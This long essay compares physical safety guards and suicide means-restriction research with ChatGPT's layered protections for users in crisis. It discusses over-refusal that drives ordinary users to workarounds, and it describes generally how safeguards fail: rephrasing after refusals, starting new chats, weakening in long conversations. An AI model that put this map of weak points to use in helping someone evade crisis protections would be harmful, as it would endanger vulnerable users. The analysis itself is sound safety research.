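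The ordinary guard on a table saw covers the blade, but a woodworker has to take it off for some cuts and may not put it back. A newer modular guard is easier to remove and refit, and US manufacturers' voluntary standard has required it since 2010. According to CPSC (2023), a study of injuries in 2017 indicated that the risk might be lower on saws with this guard.

In 2004 SawStop began selling saws that detect skin. CPSC staff say the saw senses contact with the body electrically and triggers a mechanical brake. The blade stops in under five milliseconds, usually leaving a small cut. The National Consumers League says in *NCL Blasts FTC for Undermining Table Saw Safety Standards* that the technology prevents 70% to 90% of injuries, but the League was campaigning to make it compulsory.

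SawStop's saws have a bypass mode that turns off the safety brake for cutting metal and very wet wood. These materials conduct electricity and can set off the brake, which ruins the brake cartridge and often the blade. Such false alarms are expensive enough to give careful woodworkers a reason to use the bypass. The bypass ends when the saw stops, so they can't easily leave it on by mistake.

Consumer Federation of America (2024) cites Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimates that table saw blades caused 26,501 injuries treated in emergency rooms in 2017 and another 22,675 treated elsewhere. The CPSC began work on a rule in 2011 and eventually proposed that a saw must limit the cut to 3.5 millimeters when the blade touches a person. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'* reports the Federal Trade Commission's objection that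 the rule would force manufacturers to use one company's patented braking technology. When the CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, announced the end of several proposed rules, he cited unnecessary costs and reduced competition. Neither objection concerned whether the brake works. The CPSC formally withdrew the saw proposal in September 2025 and would have to start again with a new one (CPSC, 2025).

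### When a refusal is the guard

A refusal can block a legitimate task, just as a machine guard can. A nurse may need to know about a dangerous drug, and a bereaved father may want to understand how his son died. If the chatbot refuses, either of them has a reason to rephrase the question until it answers, and each attempt takes only seconds.

If this happens often, ordinary users learn to treat refusals as obstacles and may tell others what works, as the machine makers' technicians did. A workaround may also remain in effect after it is needed, like a guard that nobody put back. Text typed to get one harmless answer stays in the conversation and may still make the model less cautious hours later.

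The order of remedies applies fairly well to these users. OpenAI's safe completions, in which the model answers as much as it safely can, resemble a safe operating mode. A special mode for professionals would be riskier, since people would probably misuse it as factory workers misused process observation. If a company offers one anyway, it should be hard to obtain and should expire, like the bypass on the saw.

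The analogy between machine guards and AI safeguards fails for users in a suicidal crisis. A designer can give a machine operator a safe way to make a part, but a suicidal user may be seeking the hazard itself, in which case no convenient alternative will satisfy the request. Child-resistant caps work because adults have abilities that young children lack. A chatbot can't rely on such a difference, because the user who defeats the safeguard is also the person it protects.

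The later remedies then matter more. Making the guard harder to defeat helped the factory for only a few shifts, but a delay of even a few hours can matter a great deal when a person's intent may pass. Opioid tablets that are harder to misuse and limits on the size of medicine packs both create this kind of delay. Removing the incentive may still help when the person partly wants relief or someone to listen, which a chatbot can offer without giving dangerous information.

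Serving legitimate users better would also make the remaining attempts easier to interpret. Suppose 1,000 people try to get around a refusal, and 50 of them are in danger. If better answers satisfy 80% of the other 950, only 190 of those will keep trying, and the share of people in danger among those who persist will rise from 5% to about 21%. A company could then respond to each case with more care. This assumes that all 50 keep trying, but some might accept the safer answer and look for the rest elsewhere.

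## Barriers against intentional self-harm, and what people do instead

Suicide prevention offers the closest evidence on people who, at least for a time, want the harm a safeguard is meant to prevent. Much of this evidence concerns means restriction, which makes lethal means of suicide harder to reach. The standard worry is substitution, where people switch to another method, product or service when one is blocked.

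*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* argues for barriers because suicidal crises are usually short and people often prefer one particular means. If a barrier delays them, the crisis may pass before they try another means. Those who do switch may choose a less deadly one and survive.

If all this is right, a barrier can save lives even when some people defeat it and others turn to another means. Suppose 100 people would have died without a barrier. With one, 20 get past it and die. Of the other 80, 20 turn to another means, which kills half of them, so 30 people die instead of 100.

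### How long a crisis lasts

Interviews with people who survived a suicide attempt suggest that the time between thought and action is often very short. *The duration of the suicidal process* (2009) reports interviews with 82 patients within three days of an attempt, 48% of whom said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first current thought of suicide and the attempt. *When?*, from Harvard's Means Matter, describes a study of people who nearly died, in which about a quarter had acted within five minutes of deciding to and another 47% within an hour. *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, by Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, found a median of 30 minutes among patients in India.

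Estimates of how long a suicidal crisis lasts depend on when researchers start counting and how often they ask. *The characteristics of the suicide attempter*, which covers 2,274 emergency patients at a Japanese hospital, counts from the time suicidal thoughts developed. About 60% attempted suicide the same day, but 19% did so more than a week later. In *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023), a severe state of suicidal desire lasted an estimated 9.5 hours when participants were asked the usual few times a day, and 1.4 hours when they were asked much more often.

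Other survivors describe a much slower process. *The forever decision* (2024) reports on interviews with 27 Dutch adults who had attempted suicide in the past year, and they had chosen their method a median of six years earlier. The sample was small and recruited partly through social media. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict the others, because someone can have a plan for years and then act on it during a brief crisis.

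A more awkward problem is that all of these people survived. In *The duration of the suicidal process*, patients who took longer to go from considering suicide to attempting it also had a stronger wish to die. People who die may therefore have planned for longer, on average, than the people researchers can interview. Many attempts do seem to follow a short crisis, but this is less certain for the most dangerous ones. If someone talks to a chatbot for months, a delay may get them through one night, but they may need it again the next week.

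### Whether people stick to one means

Deisenhammer, Kuen and colleagues, in *Stability in the choice of method*, asked 130 patients which methods they had considered before their suicide attempt. Throughout the crisis, 63% had thought of only one method, while 27% used a different method from the one they first had in mind. People were more likely to stay with one method if the crisis lasted an hour or less, which suggests that barriers work best against sudden attempts.

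The Dutch survivors are evidence against the idea of a short crisis and some evidence for this one, since a choice someone made six years ago is probably a firm preference. But someone with a firm preference may still consider other methods. Among the patients with more than one attempt, fewer than half had used the same method every time.

### What happens to people who are stopped

The best-known follow-up, Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978), traced 515 people whom police or others had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, and about 5% had died by suicide. So most people who were stopped did not go on to die by suicide somewhere else.

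Seiden's study is limited as evidence for barriers. Someone had talked to these people or held on to them, and many then got psychiatric care, neither of which a fence provides. People who let themselves be stopped may also have been more ambivalent than those who did not. And the 5% who later died by suicide is many times the rate in the general population.

Hospital records support Seiden's finding that most people survive, but the risk continues after the crisis. *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* combines many studies and estimates that 16% of patients harm themselves again, without dying, within a year. *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide* followed a large group of young people after their first hospital visit for self-harm. Within a year, 17% had harmed themselves again, about half of them in the first month, and 0.26%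 had died by suicide. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* found that people were still dying by suicide almost four decades after an attempt.

A delay of some hours helps most people, but the following weeks are risky, and someone should use the time to get the person help.

### When British gas changed

Until the 1960s, the gas that British homes used for cooking and heating was poisonous. Suppliers gradually replaced it with safer gas for reasons unrelated to suicide, which makes the change a natural experiment. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reports that suicides by gas in England and Wales fell by more than 80% between 1962–63 and 1970–71, and suicides overall fell by 33%.

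Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell in every age group and both sexes, and concluded that the safer gas was probably the cause. The economy can't easily explain the fall, because unemployment rose over the same years, and in other developed countries rising unemployment went with more suicides (Kreitman and Platt, *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*).

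Some people switched to other methods. Kreitman found that suicides by other means generally increased, markedly in some groups, and *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* notes that the British shift was clearest among women and younger men. Lim and colleagues calculated that suicides by other means in England and Wales rose by 28% over roughly a decade, which offset part of the gain but far from all of it.

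After similar changes to gas in other countries, overall suicide rates rose by 12% in West Germany, 31% in the Netherlands and 34% in Belgium, but substitution can't account for most of this. In Belgium, gas suicides fell by about 0.6 per 100,000 people, while suicides by other means rose by about 5.9. Even if everyone the safer gas stopped had died another way, that would explain only a tenth of that rise. Gas had accounted for less than 5% of Belgian suicides, compared with roughly two fifths in England and Wales, so making it safe could not have done much to offset a rising trend.

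Lim and colleagues also tested for substitution across 29 restrictions on poisons in various countries. If everyone switched to another method, each fall in suicides by the restricted poison would be matched by an equal rise in other suicides. They found almost no relationship between the two changes. This does not rule out substitution, because suicide rates by other methods fluctuated by more than the restrictions' typical effect, which could hide a good deal of switching.

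Stronger evidence comes from bans on the most toxic farm chemicals. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 earlier reviews. In the better studies of these bans, overall suicide rates fell by 7% to 45%. The overall rate includes suicides by people who switched to another method, but influences other than the bans may have contributed to the fall.

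### Smaller packs of medicine

A 1998 law limited how much of a common painkiller British shops could sell in one pack. The limit is a weak barrier because a determined person can get around it, which makes it a fairly good comparison for a chatbot's refusal.

Deaths from paracetamol in England and Wales fell from an average of 212 a year in the six years before the pack-size law to 154 in the six years after it, but the researchers who reported this saw little evidence that the law was responsible. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, expected that conclusion to puzzle readers. Deaths from other medicines were also falling, which is one reason for doubt. A later analysis used more years of data, allowed for the existing trend, and put the reduction at 43%. Lim and colleagues found no clear change in suicides by other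 means.

Steeg and colleagues call the evidence on deaths mixed. The evidence on hospital admissions is more consistent, with falls of 11% to 31% in five of six studies. The law probably saved lives, but people still overdose on the drug very often, and a small inconvenience is unlikely to do more than reduce the number of overdoses.

### Barriers and nets on bridges

Barriers at places known for suicides have larger effects. In Jane Pirkis and colleagues' meta-analysis of nine studies, suicides fell by 86% at the sites with barriers and rose by 44% at similar sites nearby. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* reports a net fall of 28% in all suicides by jumping in the cities concerned (95% confidence interval 13% to 40%).

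The three percentages are consistent if a little over half of the deaths originally happened at the sites that got barriers. For every 100 deaths before the barriers, deaths at those sites fell from about 55 to 8, while deaths elsewhere rose from about 45 to 65. On these rough figures, switching to other sites offset about two fifths of the reduction.

That may be too pessimistic. According to *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges*, the numbers at nearby sites were so small that a fall was almost as likely as a rise. One of the larger studies had found 63% more suicides at nearby bridges just after a barrier went up. Later work by the same researchers found that the increase was short-lived and probably due to news coverage, and that suicides at those bridges were down 20% in the long run. But a separate analysis that Steeg and colleagues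 describe as showing "no significant increase" elsewhere has a central estimate of 46% more, almost the same as Pirkis's, and is too imprecise to rule out zero. Steeg and colleagues add that the reviews repeatedly count the same few sites, and they rate 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality.

The Golden Gate Bridge got a steel net in January 2024. BMJ Group's *Findings highlight the importance of barriers to prevent suicides by jumping* reports that suicides there fell 73%, from 2.48 a month between 2000 and mid-2018, before construction began, to 0.67 a month in the net's first year. *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Net Inspires New Federal Barrier Bill* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that four people died there in 2025, compared with about 30 in a typical year before the net, and that nobody died from June to December.

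Fewer people now seem to go to the bridge to die. SFist (2026) reports 94 aborted attempts there in 2025, about half the annual average. Those who no longer go may have stayed at home and recovered, or gone somewhere else. The researchers who studied the first year could not check whether people went to other sites or switched to other methods. The bill in Maxwell's headline, which two senators introduced in September 2026, would pay for more barriers and for research on which ones work best.

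*Effectiveness of surveillance technology for the prevention of suicides in public spaces* describes a South Korean bridge that got cameras to detect unusual behavior in 2015 and a better barrier in late 2017. The cameras more than doubled the number of times rescuers stepped in, but deaths did not clearly change. After the barrier was added, deaths fell by 77%. The numbers were small, so the cameras may still have saved some people. A chatbot company should get better at noticing repeated attempts, as argued earlier, but this study is a reason not to relax refusals when it does.

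### OxyContin

In August 2010, Purdue Pharma replaced its painkiller OxyContin, a strong opioid that many Americans misused, with a version that was harder to tamper with. The new version still worked for patients who took it as prescribed, so in principle it was close to an ideal safeguard.

Misuse of OxyContin fell after the drug was reformulated to deter abuse. Theodore Cicero, Matthew Ellis and Hilary Surratt (2012), in *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin*, surveyed 2,566 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug dropped from 36% to 13% in less than two years. But of 103 people they questioned in more detail, 24% had found a way around the new design and 66% had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

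To find out how the new OxyContin tablets affected deaths, economists compared states. Every state got the tablets at the same time, but misuse of OxyContin had been much more common in some states than in others. If the new tablets pushed people to heroin, heroin deaths should have grown fastest where misuse had been most common. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula (2018) found this pattern in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, estimated that each death the new tablets prevented was replaced by a heroin death. Powell and Pacula later found that deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs also grew faster in the states with more misuse, years after the change.

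These studies can't completely separate the effect of the new tablets from other differences between the states, such as how easily dealers could supply heroin. The new tablets may also have kept some people from ever starting, a benefit that is hard to see in data dominated by people who were already dependent. But the evidence that Purdue's safer tablets did not make its former users safer is strong enough that I would not trust any safeguard just because use of the blocked product went down.

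### Blocking yourself from gambling

Some online gamblers ask for a barrier themselves while they are thinking clearly, to restrain themselves later when they are not. In Britain, they can sign up to a scheme called GAMSTOP, which blocks them from every licensed gambling site for at least six months. They can't cancel early. Sweden has had a similar national register, Spelpaus, since 2019.

Some people who block themselves from gambling later get around the block. Anders Håkansson and Carolina Widinghoff (2020), in *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, surveyed online gamblers in Sweden, and 38% of those who had used the national self-exclusion register said they had gambled anyway. Most did not report doing so, even though the register covers only licensed companies and unlicensed sites are easy to reach. The group was small and described its own behavior, and the survey can't show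 how much more these people would have gambled without the block.

A chatbot company could let users set limits of this kind while they are well. This would help only those who anticipated a crisis. It is harder to decide how long any restriction should last after someone discloses suicidal thoughts.

### When people switch

Substitution did little to undo the British gas change and nearly everything to undo the new OxyContin. Three differences probably explain most of this.

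Opioid dependence brings craving and withdrawal every day, so a delay of a few hours does not help, whereas a suicidal crisis may pass in that time. Heroin is also a close replacement for OxyContin because it acts on the body in much the same way, while many suicidal people have only one means in mind. The effort of switching differs too. A gambler can find another site in a minute, but a person at a bridge has to form a new plan and travel somewhere else.

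How dangerous the alternative is matters as much as how many people choose it. If a share *s* of the people a safeguard stops switch to an alternative that is *r* times as dangerous as what they were denied, the switching cancels a fraction *s* × *r* of the safeguard's benefit. If 60% switch and the alternative is equally dangerous, the safeguard still prevents 40% of the harm among those it stops. If the alternative is twice as dangerous, *s* × *r* is 1.2, and the safeguard does more harm than good. For the bridges, *s* × *r* was about 0.4 at worst, and for OxyContin it was about 1.

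A chatbot user's wish to die may pass, as it may for a person on a bridge, but the user can switch to a search engine or another chatbot as easily as a gambler can find another place to bet.

### Is information a means?

Unlike a net under a bridge, a chatbot that withholds information doesn't change what a person can physically do, and the same facts may be in a library, on a website or in another chatbot's reply. On this view, a refusal is mostly symbolic. It inconveniences nurses, novelists and bereaved parents, and delays a determined person by a few minutes.

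Even when information is available elsewhere, a person in crisis may not find it, understand it and act on it in time. A few minutes can matter, since nearly half of the patients in *The duration of the suicidal process* acted within ten minutes. Unlike a library, a chatbot answers at once, adapts the answer to the person's circumstances and takes follow-up questions, so it can remove the searching, doubt and confusion that might otherwise have delayed the person until the crisis passed.

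Some evidence suggests that knowledge of a means of suicide matters as well as access to it. *Suicide epidemics* examined three periods, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan, when a new method of suicide spread. Overall suicide rates rose in five of six cases (men and women in each period), almost entirely because of the new method. If the new methods had only replaced old ones, overall rates would have stayed about the same. But the means was often becoming easier to obtain at the same time, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of information.

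In 1987, Austrian suicide experts persuaded newspapers to stop reporting suicides on Vienna's subway in dramatic detail. In *Preventing suicide by influencing mass-media reporting*, Elmar Etzersdorfer and Gernot Sonneck (1998) found that suicides and attempts on the subway fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of that year and then stayed low, although the trains and platforms had not changed. This is only a before-and-after comparison in one city, but it suggests that words can affect suicide even when the means remains available.

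Words can also help. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, found that Austrian suicide rates tended to fall after articles about people who had considered suicide and coped without acting on it. The study shows only an association, and a newspaper article is much less personal than a conversation.

The argument that the facts are available elsewhere is reasonable when applied to information, but it doesn't justify encouragement, such as agreeing that someone would be better off dead. Bereaved parents and nurses lose nothing if a chatbot never does this. Unlike a bridge barrier, a chatbot can keep talking to the person after it refuses, which may make them less likely to look elsewhere.

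Nobody has good figures for *s* and *r* here. A company can see that a user stopped asking, but not whether the user went to bed, called a friend or opened another website. The studies of gas and bridges counted deaths across whole populations, and the effect of changing one chatbot's refusals may be too small to show up in such counts, especially when companies change their models every few months.

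Researchers could start with people who have survived an attempt. Clinicians already ask these patients how long the crisis lasted and which methods they considered. They could also ask whether a chatbot or website had refused a request, what the patient did in the next hour, and whether anything in the conversation had made the patient hesitate. These interviews would miss people who died, as existing ones do, but with permission from families, investigators could look for the same information in the records they left.

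## The layers of protection in a chatbot

A message to a chatbot may pass through about ten safeguards, from settings that apply before the user types anything to people who can contact a parent or close the account. OpenAI has published more about its safeguards than most of its competitors have, so ChatGPT is the main example.

### Age and account settings

ChatGPT has stricter rules for users under 18. People give their age when they sign up, but a 13-year-old can easily claim to be 19, so OpenAI also estimates their age. The estimate uses signals such as the general topics someone discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had the account, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The estimate can change, so someone who has used the adult version for months may be switched to the teen version.

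OpenAI emails users when it moves them to the teen version of ChatGPT. Adults can leave that version by giving a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company that verifies ages. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. Like a child-resistant cap, this check is something an adult can get past and a child usually can't. The weak point is the age estimate that decides who is moved to the teen version. *ChatGPT for Teens*, a 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that accounts registered to 19-year-olds never moved to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13.

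OpenAI launched the current teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It is a set of settings, classifiers and other features that ChatGPT turns on for an account, not a separate app. These reduce graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, romantic role-play and content that promotes extreme dieting. Under OpenAI's rules for this version, ChatGPT also should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Teens can't turn off the main content filter, though a parent with a linked account may be able to.

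Age settings do nothing for a vulnerable adult, whose account looks like any other adult's until the conversation shows signs of danger.

### Checking the message and its history

Automated systems check what users send. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. Like blocklists, it catches only what someone has already listed. Both are probably of little use for conversations about suicide, where the same words can come from a person in danger, a worried friend or a novelist.

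A message can also look harmless by itself. Suppose a user says on Monday that they feel hopeless, then opens a new chat on Thursday and asks an ordinary question about medicine. A system that considers only the second chat would find no sign of danger. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries to deal with this. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

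Safety summaries make it harder for a user to escape a conversation's history by starting a new one, which is otherwise a very easy way around the safeguards. OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited time. There is a good privacy reason for this, since few people want a company to keep a permanent record of their mental health crisis. But suicidal thoughts can return after months, and the summary may no longer exist by then.

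### Choosing a model

ChatGPT can use a router, which is software that picks the model for each reply. The router normally chooses between a fast model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at greater length before answering. OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. It reported that, in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

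Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch is temporary and applies message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison 2025).

OpenAI soon changed the plan. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), users who had selected automatic mode or a non-reasoning model would now get GPT-5 Instant in these moments, because it could help them more quickly. Speed matters to someone in distress, but OpenAI had planned to use a reasoning model partly because it was harder to manipulate. OpenAI has released newer models since then, so the tradeoff may be different now.

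### Writing and checking the reply

The chosen model writes the reply, and its training makes that reply more likely to be safe. With safe completions, it can often refuse one part of a request and still help with the rest. In one of Common Sense Media's tests on an account registered to a 13-year-old, ChatGPT would not help hide signs of an eating disorder from a parent, but it explained which symptoms meant physical danger and repeatedly told the teen to talk to her mother and see a pediatrician. A flat refusal would have withheld this advice too.

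OpenAI says its September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and refuses unnecessarily less often. Fewer unnecessary refusals also give ordinary users less reason to learn workarounds.

Another classifier then checks the reply and blocks it if it breaks the rules the model was trained to follow. OpenAI also blocks images of self-harm for everyone. It applies stronger protections to minors and people who use ChatGPT without logging in.

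The stricter treatment of people who have not logged in makes sense, whatever OpenAI's reason for it. They have no account history, linked parent or trusted contact, so several other layers can't protect them.

### Crisis referrals and break reminders

When someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT refers them to 988 in the United States, to the Samaritans in Britain, and elsewhere to an online directory of helplines. An OpenAI help page explains what a call is like and suggests text, online chat or WhatsApp for people who can't talk on the phone. Making helplines easier to use is worthwhile because friction, which can make a refusal more effective, makes a referral less effective.

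ChatGPT may also suggest a break during long sessions. Common Sense Media's testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts on the teen version, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions split across several chats. The reminder therefore seems to depend on the length of a single chat rather than how long the person has used ChatGPT that day.

### Alerts to parents

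A parent can receive alerts only after linking accounts with their teenager. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says alerts are then on by default, though the system may not be able to send one for a few hours.

Trained reviewers look at self-harm and eating disorder cases before an alert goes to parents. Parents also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence. An alert describes the type of concern but includes none of the conversation, and parents can't read their teenager's chats. Parents can set quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, but this setting is off by default.

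The teenager can end the alerts at any time by unlinking the accounts, but not secretly, because ChatGPT then notifies the parent. An alcohol interlock works on the same principle when it records tampering.

The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as 18 or older. The parent's alerts and the teen content protections then stop, although OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains how to turn the content filter back on. The new adult can set up a similar alert through Trusted Contact. Until they do, ChatGPT has nobody to notify, even if it alerted their parents a month earlier.

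### Trusted Contact

Adults have been able to name someone for ChatGPT to notify since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the company's help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe how it works:

1. The user opens ChatGPT's settings and names one adult, such as a friend or relative. This is optional.
2. ChatGPT sends that person an invitation that explains the role. They have a week to accept, and if they don't, the user can choose someone else.
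3. Automated systems look for conversations about suicide that suggest a serious danger.
4. If the systems flag a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to start.
5. Trained reviewers assess the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. It says that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in. It includes no chat content.

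OpenAI's launch post described the alert's trigger as self-harm, but the help page now refers to suicide. The alert may therefore not cover people who injure themselves without wanting to die.

OpenAI says ChatGPT warns the user before a conversation goes to reviewers for this purpose. The warning respects the user's privacy and may prompt them to call the contact themselves, which is probably the best outcome. It also gives a user who doesn't want help time to react, for example by trying to remove the contact.

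An hour is fast for human review but too slow for people who go from thought to attempt within minutes. An alert could still help many others, especially those who return to the subject night after night.

Users have to set up Trusted Contact before a crisis, and they may not know it exists. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature during setup. When she asked ChatGPT about it, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT may suggest Trusted Contact when a user's typed messages show suicidal thoughts and significant distress, and that the feature did not yet work with voice. That suggestion may come too late for the current crisis, because the contact must first see and accept the invitation.

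OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, the Johns Hopkins suicide prevention researcher, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. OpenAI could ask every new adult user to name a contact or decline, as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact.

### Human review and account bans

Reviewers can consider context a classifier may miss, such as the surrounding conversation and the user's past behavior, but their time is limited. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, one critic asked OpenAI to publish how many chats it flags and reviews each day, how many people do the work and how long they spend on each review.

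The number of reviewers OpenAI needs depends on how many at-risk users have a trusted contact. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to Common Sense Media. At OpenAI's earlier estimate of 0.15%, about 1.5 million of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If all of them had a trusted contact, spending ten minutes reviewing each case would take roughly 250,000 hours a week, the work of more than 6,000 full-time reviewers. If only 1% did, about 60 reviewers would be enough. OpenAI describes its team as small, and a small team can handle the work more easily while few people are enrolled. If OpenAI promoted Trusted Contact successfully, it would have to hire many more reviewers or review fewer of the flagged conversations.

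OpenAI can also disable a user's account, ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. The company describes these measures mostly as a response to violence, but it may also prohibit attempts to circumvent its safeguards. That rule could apply as easily to a suicidal person who keeps trying to get around a refusal as to a fraudster, although a ban would affect the two very differently.

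### Which layers depend on the user

The same questions that distinguish an airbag from a seat belt apply to each of these safeguards. The table also shows what information each one uses and who has to act.

| Layer | What it uses | Who acts | Does it need the user's action? | Can the user notice it? | Can the user switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age estimation | Account activity | Software | No | Yes, if the account moves | Adults can, by verifying their age |
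| Teen content filter | Account age | Software | No | Yes, in settings | No, but a linked parent may be able to |
| Message checks | Messages and behavior | Software | No | Usually not | No |
| Safety summaries | Earlier chats | Software | No | Usually not | OpenAI has announced no switch |
| Router | Current conversation | Software | No | Yes, by asking which model is active | Not by choosing another model |
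| Model training | Conversation so far | Model | No | Yes, when it declines | No, but later messages can weaken it |
| Reply classifier | Reply | Software | No | Only when it blocks something | No |
| Crisis referral | Current conversation | User | Yes, contacting the helpline | Yes | The user can ignore it |
| Break reminder | Apparently, length of one chat | User | Yes, stopping | Yes | The user can ignore it |
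| Parental alert | Flagged conversations | Reviewer, then parent | Yes, linking accounts | Yes, when linking | Yes, but the parent finds out |
| Trusted Contact | Flagged conversations | Reviewer, then contact | Yes, enrolling in advance | Yes, ChatGPT warns the user | Yes, by removing the contact |
| Human review for Trusted Contact | Flagged conversation in context | Reviewer | Yes, enrolling in advance | Yes, ChatGPT warns the user | Yes, by removing the contact |
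| Account ban | Account history | Reviewer | No | Yes | No, but the user can appeal |

Parental alerts and Trusted Contact, two of the safeguards that OpenAI has promoted most, are active protections. They work only for people who enroll and stay enrolled. Crisis referrals reach more people, but they also depend on what the person does next.

The passive layers keep working when the user doesn't cooperate, but most of them only change what appears on the screen. ChatGPT can bring in a friend or parent only if the user agreed in advance. In the earlier arithmetic on repeated attempts, the passive layers lower the chance that any one attempt succeeds. For an adult with no trusted contact, they do little to raise the chance that a failed attempt leads to help from another person.

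Enrollment may also be lowest among the people who need it most, as seat belt use is. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR she was not sure a chatbot could help suicidal people overcome their reluctance to reach out. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* similarly says that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

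But some vulnerable users want this kind of protection. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's log, held focus groups with people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. They said they would like to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Unlike gamblers who sign up to GAMSTOP, ChatGPT users can back out at any time. A lock like GAMSTOP's would keep the protection in place if people changed their minds, but it could also trap someone whose contact had become abusive.

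### What other companies do

Other companies use many of the same layers. They differ most in which users they allow and what they do when a conversation becomes dangerous. The details below date from 2025 and early 2026, and some may have changed since.

Anthropic's terms required users of its chatbot, Claude, to be at least 18, so Claude had no teen version. In August 2025 the company let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, but instructed them not to when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. In December 2025 Anthropic described a classifier that checks conversations for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with crisis resources.

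Google opened its chatbot, Gemini, to children under 13 in 2025 through Family Link, its parental control service. A parent has to set up a young child's Google account, so supervision is in place before the child can use the chatbot. A teenager can start using ChatGPT without linking their account to a parent's. Google's approach is harder to extend to older teenagers, who can open accounts themselves.

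Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it worked on a new version with parental controls. This removed the chatbots most likely to feel like a friend, but teenagers could still use Meta AI, its general assistant, for things like homework. Adam Raine's case also began with using a chatbot for homework.

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (late 2025) covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and rated the use of chatbots for mental health support an unacceptable risk for teenagers. Some specialized services respond much faster than ChatGPT aims to. When the organization tested AI mental health apps made for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Such an app can treat each alarm as urgent because it has far fewer users than ChatGPT, and a larger share of them are probably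 in distress.

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, went furthest by ending open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. The ban is a passive protection, since teenagers don't have to do anything for it to apply, but it depends on correctly identifying who is under 18. Teenagers can also switch to another chatbot, so the ban's benefit depends on how many do and how dangerous that chatbot is.

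## How chatbot protections fail when a user pushes against them

Chatbot protections can fail inside a conversation, when a model or classifier misjudges the text, or outside it, when nobody has switched a protection on or the user goes somewhere it doesn't apply. A determined user can exploit both kinds of failure, but many of the same weaknesses also leave people unprotected when they aren't trying to get around the safeguards.

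### Long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues point out in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that Microsoft had a similar problem in 2023. Late in a long exchange with the journalist Kevin Roose, its Bing chatbot behaved alarmingly, and the company temporarily capped the length of sessions.

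Chatbot protections can weaken in long conversations, likely because after hundreds of messages the user's words and the chatbot's own earlier replies make up nearly all of the model's input. That text can make the model less likely to respond as cautiously as it was trained to. Models also tend to perform worse as their input grows, whatever the topic.

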